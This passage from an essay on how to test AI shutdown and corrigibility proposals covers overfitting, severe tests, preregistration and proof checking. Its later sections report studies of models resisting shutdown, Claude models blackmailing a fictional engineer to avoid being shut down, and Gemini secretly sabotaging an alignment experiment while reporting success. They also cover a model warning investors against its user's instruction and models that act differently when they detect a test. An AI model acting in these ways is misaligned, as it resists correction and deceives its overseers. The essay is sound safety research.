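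The table makes this look more exact than it is. Akaike's criterion works best with far more data than a dozen verdicts, and nobody knows the value of *r*. The adjustable parts are also hard to count. Williamson points out that a single number can encode any finite list of numbers, so a designer could hide a long list of exceptions in what looks like one parameter.

Modern neural networks raise a different doubt about this approach. Some have enormous numbers of parameters and fit noisy training data exactly, yet predict new data well, which researchers call benign overfitting. According to *What is overfitting* (2021), this is puzzling only to people who expect simpler models to generalise better. In *Biting Bullets*, Daniel Greco reports Williamson's reply that philosophers usually want understanding, which a black box with trillions of parameters can't give them. That reply doesn't help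 with a safety rule, which is mainly meant to give the right answer in new situations. It seems more relevant that these networks learn from huge numbers of examples, whereas Filan collected only fourteen.

McIntyre's *Parsimony and Overfitting* (2026) raises a more serious objection. Simplicity protects scientists against *noise*, meaning errors that scatter in all directions. But McIntyre argues that when intuitions go wrong, the cause is usually *bias*, which pushes the errors in one direction, and simplicity doesn't correct for that. Suppose the true relation is *y* = *x* and an instrument always reads 1 too high. At *x* = 1 to 5, it reads 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The wrong line, *y* = *x* + 1, fits these readings perfectly and is about as simple as the true one. It will fit every new reading too, so taking more readings won't reveal the error.

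This seems to count against Williamson in particular, since a heuristic that everybody shares would produce this kind of error. The damage depends on how widely the heuristic fails. The persistence heuristic fails mainly near boundaries, so if a simple theory fits many other cases, the few verdicts it does not match could still be recognized as the heuristic's mistakes. If a bias affected every verdict on shutdown, its errors would not stand out in this way. A proposal could then keep matching people's verdicts on new cases, which would show only that it had captured what people think.

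### What a match is worth

Even when the verdicts are right, a proposal may match them only because its designer kept adjusting it until it did. Philosophers of science call this *accommodation*, as opposed to *prediction*, where the theory comes first and then agrees with data that weren't used to build it. Prediction seems to support a theory more than accommodation does. Some philosophers hold the *null-support thesis*, that data give a theory no support if its author used them to build it.

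An obvious objection is that a theory's history can't affect whether it is true. Two people might write the same formula, one after revising it to fit fourteen cases and the other without seeing any of them. An agent that followed the formula would behave identically either way, so one person's formula can't be safer than the other's.

On the other side, *State of the field* describes a scientist who fits a theory to existing data and then pretends to have predicted them. The philosopher Michael Gardner thought this would be dishonest, much like fabricating results, which would be hard to explain if only the theory and the data mattered.

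Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober resolve most of this in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. A theory's history can be evidence of how well its author guarded against overfitting, though it doesn't make the theory true. An author who overfitted the data would probably predict badly, so a successful prediction suggests that the author balanced simplicity against fit. The scientist who lies about a prediction is faking that evidence. If readers can examine the method and see that it guards against overfitting, it matters much less whether the theory came before the data. In the example of the two people, anyone who knew both histories should trust the formula equally whichever person offers it, because the second person has shown that someone can arrive at it without knowing any of the fourteen cases.

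A case's date therefore doesn't determine whether it is fresh. Early writers on prediction often relied on dates, but Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that others ask whether the theorist designed the hypothesis to fit the data. The sushi restaurant case, which Krakovna and colleagues published in 2018, would still be a fresh test for a designer who had never heard of it.

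Dellsén also argues that accommodation has one advantage over prediction. Scientists who have committed to a prediction have a motive to make the data agree with it, whereas nobody could have manipulated older data to suit a theory that didn't exist yet. When one person writes both the definition and the cases, as Harms did with the stories about Cora, the cases can end up fitting the definition even without dishonesty.

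The philosopher Deborah Mayo says that a claim passes a *severe test* only if the test would very probably have exposed a flaw in the claim if there had been one. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty, which gave it eight chances to pass, so their test was not very severe. The three SafeLife tasks that Turner and colleagues hadn't used for tuning were a more severe test.

### A worked example

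Suppose that one proposal in ten is sound. A sound proposal passes a fresh case 90% of the time and fails the other 10% because the verdict or the derivation is wrong. An unsound proposal passes half the time. These invented numbers illustrate how the share of sound proposals combines with the two pass rates.

If the designer kept adjusting the proposal until it passed a case, it passes that case whether or not it is sound. The probability that the proposal is sound therefore stays at 10%, however many such cases it passes.

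Three passes on fresh cases give

(0.1 × 0.9<sup>3</sup>) / (0.1 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> + 0.9 × 0.5<sup>3</sup>) = 0.0729 / 0.1854

or about 39%. If the proposal instead fails its first fresh case, the probability is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.01 / 0.46

or about 2%. That is low, but it isn't zero, and a community that treats it as zero is using an error-fragile method. One failure still outweighs several passes. A proposal that passes three fresh cases and then fails a fourth is back to about 11%.

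The value of a pass depends heavily on how often unsound proposals would pass too, which is where severity comes in.

| Chance that an unsound proposal passes | After one pass | After three passes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 17% | 39% | 2% |
| 10% | 50% | 99% | 1% |

One pass on the hardest kind of case is stronger evidence that a proposal is sound than three passes on the moderately hard kind. If sound and unsound proposals pass equally often, as in the first row, even many passes provide no evidence that a proposal is sound.

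Failing a case is weaker evidence against a proposal when the verdict on that case is doubtful. Suppose people are so unsure about the biscuit case that a sound proposal matches the verdict only 60% of the time, and an unsound one 50% of the time. Failing the case then lowers the probability that the proposal is sound from 10% to about 8%, which is little reason to redesign it.

The calculation for three passes assumes that the cases are independent. A vase on a table, a vase on a shelf and a vase on the floor are closer to one test than to three, because a proposal that handles one will probably handle them all. Passing all three should leave the probability much nearer 17% than 39%.

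Known cases give a proposal no support if its designer could have made it fit them no matter what, but they can support a less flexible proposal. Suppose a rule has only one adjustable number. Suppose also that every sound rule of this kind can match the known cases, but only one unsound rule in five can match them at any setting. A match then raises the probability that the rule is sound from 10% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%. This is roughly what Hitchcock and Sober's view would lead us to expect. The null-support thesis is therefore too strong as a general principle. It comes closest to the truth for proposals that their designers can keep patching without limit.

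### Monsters and patches

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. His main example in *Proofs and Refutations* is Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces. If *V* is the number of corners, *E* the number of edges and *F* the number of faces, then

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2

An ordinary cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many vertices, edges and faces, so it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

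One response is to call the hollow cube a monster and redefine "polyhedron" to exclude it. For example, a mathematician can say that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra. Lakatos called this *monster-barring*. It keeps the formula true but doesn't explain why the hollow cube violated it. Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof, find the step that fails for the hollow cube, and make that step an explicit condition of the theorem.

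The better repairs to utility indifference followed the second course, since they replaced the step in the reasoning that had caused the coin failure. Monster-barring is more tempting when a proposal depends on a flexible term such as "default action" or "shutdown", and it does more harm than in mathematics. A mathematician can stop talking about hollow cubes, but if a designer decides that cutting the power doesn't count as shutdown, the robot will still have to do something when people reach for the cable, and Thornley's robot would protect the cable.

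Lakatos later proposed a way to judge a whole series of theories. A research programme is *progressive* if its changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is *degenerating* if the changes only deal with known problems. When the planet Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers saved Newton's theory by supposing that another planet was pulling on it. This was a patch, but it implied that the other planet should be visible in a particular part of the sky, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune there. Williamson complains that the long definitions of knowledge led to no comparable discovery.

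By this standard, a patch isn't bad just because a counterexample prompted it. Holtman's penalty for losing equipment gave no reason to expect success beyond what U<sub>S</sub> counted. But Hudson's reward should work against any costly way of avoiding shutdown, so others can look for one that it fails to prevent. Lakatos thought that a degenerating programme could recover and that it might take years to see which kind a programme was, so his distinction is more useful for judging past work than for deciding whether to switch on a machine.

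### When the agent looks for the exception

Weinberg suggests that philosophers could accept more exceptions to their claims. "Tigers have four legs" is true and useful even though some tigers have lost one, and perhaps "knowledge is justified true belief" is true in the same way. Testing such a claim against strange cases would be like checking how many legs tigers have by looking only at injured ones. Scientists similarly accept a curve that doesn't pass through a stray reading.

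This tolerance is reasonable because the usual study of tigers or curves doesn't make the exceptions turn up more often, but a powerful agent that maximises a score can do so. Suppose a formula misjudges one action in a million and scores it above every good action. Someone choosing at random would almost never pick such an action. An agent that takes the highest-scoring option will pick one whenever it is among the options the agent considers. Searching more options makes this more likely, even though the formula is no less accurate. The chance of at least one such action is about 0.1% among a thousand independent options, 63% among a million, and more than 99.99% among ten million.

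So it is risky for designers to follow Weatherson and Beckstead in giving less weight to far-fetched cases and isolated counterexamples. The asteroid case was far-fetched, but it exposed a real flaw in the fixed-weights formula. There is still reason to discount strange cases, because people have no experience to draw on when they judge them. A designer therefore has to consider such a case even though people's verdict on it may be unreliable.

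The dangerous errors in a formula are those that score a bad action too high, because they give the agent a reason to seek that action out. If the formula scores a harmless action too low, the agent will avoid it and lose a little performance. So before treating an error as an outlier, a designer needs to calculate what the agent would gain by causing the situation where it occurs. Under Harms's formula, that gain grew with the size of the disaster.

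## Ways to test a proposal on cases it was not built for

Someone has to find an error in a formula before a designer can work out what an agent would gain from it. Finding errors requires cases the formula was not built for, and some safeguard against explaining away bad results.

### Committing to an answer first

Psychologists had a similar problem with experiments. A researcher who can choose which data to leave out and which comparison to report can often find the result they hoped for. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a 2015 project that repeated published studies. The results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. Many researchers now use *preregistration*, which means publishing the hypothesis and method before collecting data. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and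 more often find no effect.

Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI models need this too, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies. To show the danger, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number pulls language models' estimates towards it, as it does people's. Across 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other settings, the results ranged from a strong human-like bias to a strong bias in the opposite direction.

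Preregistration works because the data don't exist yet, but researchers can try a prompt on an existing model before registering it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, therefore suggest registering an experiment and running it on the next model that a company releases. They tested this with questions whose answers they knew. For example, they asked models which peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, when presumably none were. Whenever one of their eleven set-ups produced a false result, they tried it on the next model, and the false result disappeared in about 73% of cases. They then preregistered the whole experiment. Of seven set-ups that had produced false results on the previous model, six did not do so on the new one. The false results that remain are presumably due to errors that the models share, which testing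 on a new model can't expose.

An imagined case needs a different arrangement, because an author can do the derivation in their head while writing down the verdict. Two people can divide the work. One writes the case and the verdict without seeing the formula, and the other fixes the formula and all its adjustable terms before doing the derivation. Nobody could then decide that Alice does no harm by keeping her golf clubs and choose the default action to match. Someone could still change a verdict afterwards, but everyone would see the change.

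Cases from other people have worked well so far. Researchers learned things about impact measures from the game SafeLife that they hadn't learned from their own grid worlds, and Harms found the flaw in his formula through a forum user's toy problem.

### Trying every agent in a small case

A computer could have found that flaw sooner. The formula failed in a case with two sets of values and three outcomes: A suits the first set, B suits the second, and C is a disaster under both. A person holds one set of values and acts on one, possibly a different one, so an agent can face four situations. It can respond to each with any of the three outcomes, so there are 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 possible agents.

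A computer can score all 81 agents with the formula in a fraction of a second. The destructive agent comes first with 5.5, and the obedient agent comes 25th with 0.5. Every agent above the obedient one brings about C for at least some people who act on their own values.

But the search works only if somebody includes C. With only A and B, there are 16 possible agents, and the obedient one comes first. Larger cases can also be too big to search completely. Four sets of values and five outcomes allow 5<sup>16</sup> agents, or about 153 billion.

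### Proving a result for a whole class of cases

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. Nayebi's first theorem applies to every one-round off-switch game of a certain kind, whatever the human and the assistant can each observe. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the assistant adds up its five scores with these weights:

| What the score rewards | Possible scores | Weight | Deferring instead of acting |
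|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring to the human | −1 or 1 | 1,000 | gains 2,000 |
| Keeping the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 400 | loses at most 400 |
| Telling the truth | −1 or 1 | 300 | loses at most 600 |
| Avoiding irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 100 | loses at most 100 |
| Doing the task | −10 to 10 | 1 | loses at most 20 |

Deferring gains 2,000 and can't lose more than 1,120, so the assistant always defers. We don't need to know anything else about the case.

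We can apply this to the file-deletion case from Garber and colleagues, in which the best plan was to run old code without asking. Nayebi's assistant asks every time. The average payoff falls from 7/4 to 1 if the assistant can't tell the human which code it has, but rises to 2 if it can, because she then makes the right choice every time.

The theorem also requires a large enough penalty for even the smallest irreversible effect. With these weights, each such effect must lower the impact score by more than 0.2, or a valuable task could outweigh the penalty. Nayebi suggests rounding small penalties up.

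A second theorem covers an assistant that has learned its scores imperfectly. Suppose it plans perfectly and every irreversible effect lowers the impact score by at least 0.5. To guarantee a failure rate below 1%, its learned total must be within about 0.07 of the true total in every possible situation, even though deferring alone changes the total by 2,000. The guarantee therefore assumes that training generalizes almost perfectly to every new case.

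The third theorem extends the result to many rounds, and its conditions are much more restrictive than they look. Let *γ* be the factor by which a reward loses value with each round of delay, and let *M* be the sum of the four safety weights plus the most the task can add. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed

2*Mγ*/(1 − *γ*)

One of these margins is always smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. That weight is less than a quarter of *M*, because *M* also includes three larger weights. So 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) must be less than 1/4, and *γ* must be less than 1/9. The guarantee covers only agents that would rather have 1 point now than 9 points in the next round. Turner and colleagues, by comparison, used a factor of 0.996 in their grid worlds. The bound on the probability of failure also grows with the number of rounds, and with *γ* = 0.1, the part that depends on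 that number is about 1.1 billion times as large for ten rounds as for one.

The theorem assumes that each subagent inherits the same five scores. This covers copies of the assistant but not the heavy machinery that runs on ordinary software. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible assistant can still do more harm than good, so the proof that people benefit uses the vigilance and caution conditions from Carey and Everitt.

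Finally, Nayebi considers an agent whose values a hacker has changed, and proves that no program can always determine whether such an agent will ever break the rules. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Someone could build an agent that runs a program and disables its own off switch if the program ever stops. A method that could always predict whether an agent will break the rules could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

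This doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular agent is safe. Nayebi also argues that an efficient randomised check is possible for a limited number of steps. If such a check relies on trial runs, it will usually miss a failure that happens once in a billion runs.

### What a proof checker certifies

By 2026, AI models had become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. Most mathematicians who write such proofs use Lean, a language in which software verifies each step. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can check their own papers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the new abilities but fear that rushing to translate all of mathematics into such languages would do lasting damage.

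The proof assistant Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person still has to check that the definitions match what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example from Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A natural way to write it in Lean is that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so this statement is false.

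People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Under Nayebi's definition, an assistant gets the full score for truthfulness if every sentence it utters is true, so an assistant that says nothing gets the full score too. A checker would accept this because it follows from the definition.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with Lean code. Because of a sign error, it withdrew three papers that had no Lean code. Lean would catch a wrong sign in a proof, but if the wrong sign were in the definition of a robot's reward, as in Carey's example, Lean could only certify theorems about the wrong reward. According to Xena, of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*,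 a collection of AI-translated mathematics, warns that people still need to check whether the Lean statements match the original ones.

Checking definitions can be a lot of work. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the best evidence for them was that the proof worked. Mathematicians already knew what the theorem should be, so a badly defined group would probably have made it false. Corrigibility has no established theorem that could expose a bad definition in the same way.

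Carlsmith discusses how much alignment research AI could take over, and divides the research by how people can check the results. Experiments produce data and formal work produces proofs, but people can check *conceptual* research, such as finding a better definition of an alignment-related idea, only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith points out that AI models are already decent at philosophy, but that people have a poor record of settling disagreements this way.

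Work on a formal proposal can therefore be easy to check in one part and hard in another. An AI can write the derivation and a computer can verify it, but these steps don't establish whether the verdict is right. An AI could also suggest verdicts, but one that has learned to please its users may repeat theirs. Carlsmith's main hope is that AI will first speed up experimental research, including experiments on how people can judge AI's conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that AI can match the best human experts at alignment research without major conceptual advances first.

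### Running the case on real models

A researcher who gives a case to a trained model can observe the behaviour instead of deriving it, but the wording of the case matters. In the shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, a message partway through a set of maths problems told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

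A sentence telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced their resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instructions were to shut down even if this interrupted its task, but only 2% of the time when shutdown was given priority over any other instruction.

DeepMind's interpretability team then investigated why models resisted shutdown. They thought the instructions were ambiguous, since a model that shut down couldn't finish the problems it had also been told to solve. When they clarified that shutdown took priority and that the way to comply was to keep asking for the next problem, all three models they tested stopped resisting. The models still didn't resist when told that they would be wiped and replaced.

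The team had changed the wording until it worked on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check that they hadn't overfitted it to that model, they tried the same wording on o3 and o4-mini, and it worked on both. They didn't try it on Grok 4, which had been the hardest to persuade.

These results make the original experiment weak evidence that models want to survive. In the first version, even the verdict is doubtful, because the user had asked for the answers and given no reason for the shutdown. Thorstad adds that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the remaining problem. But an agent that shuts down only when the instructions are perfectly clear is still worrying, because people in an emergency may not word them well.

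### Training on the test

Developers can also train a model on a case it fails. As with a patch to a proposal, the repair may not cover other cases.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

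They then tried much less similar examples, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These worked as well with about 1/28 as much data. The resulting model also did better on a broader set of tests that didn't resemble any of the training.

Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training on the test is risky because it can hide a problem without removing much of it.

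*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a clear case of this. The researchers took a version of GPT-4.1 that earlier training had made broadly misaligned and trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The retrained model gave no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it still gave many when a prompt set it up as a coding assistant.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures because newer Claude models did much better on the old blackmail tests. They wrote scenarios, had an AI auditor simulate them with many models, and read the transcripts.

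In one scenario, a model works on an alignment project at an AI company and has objected to the next experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing its key data with zeros and reporting a successful run. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered in one run, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. Such sabotage would be a serious problem for Carlsmith's plan to have AI do alignment research.

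Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures. They adjusted the scenario while testing it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model might fail in a version that nobody tried. As in the contest to elicit latent knowledge, whoever writes the cases can keep changing them until one produces a failure, which helps to find failures but is a poor way to measure how common they are.

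Some of the new cases also have less obvious verdicts. In one, a company founder hides a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. GPT-5.5 helped him in one run and warned the investors in another, after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count both as failures, but many people would approve of the warning.

### Models that recognise a test

A trained model may also behave well only because it has noticed that someone is testing it. Suppose an agent can gain 3 by breaking a rule and expects to earn another 10 if people leave it running, which they will do unless it breaks the rule during a test. If the probability of a test is *q*, breaking the rule is worth 3 + 10(1 − *q*) and obeying is worth 10, so the agent breaks the rule whenever *q* is below 30%. Someone working on paper can vary *q* and see what changes, but nobody knows its value for a trained model.

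Models are fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They measured how often each model would rank a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

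Models rarely mention that they have noticed a test, though. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found signals inside six open models that distinguished tests from real conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that it had noticed a test. Reading a model's answers is therefore a poor way to rule out that it noticed.

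There is less agreement about whether recognising a test changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, with open models, the same kind of change had little or no effect on their answers. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility that it was in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to settle the question. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.
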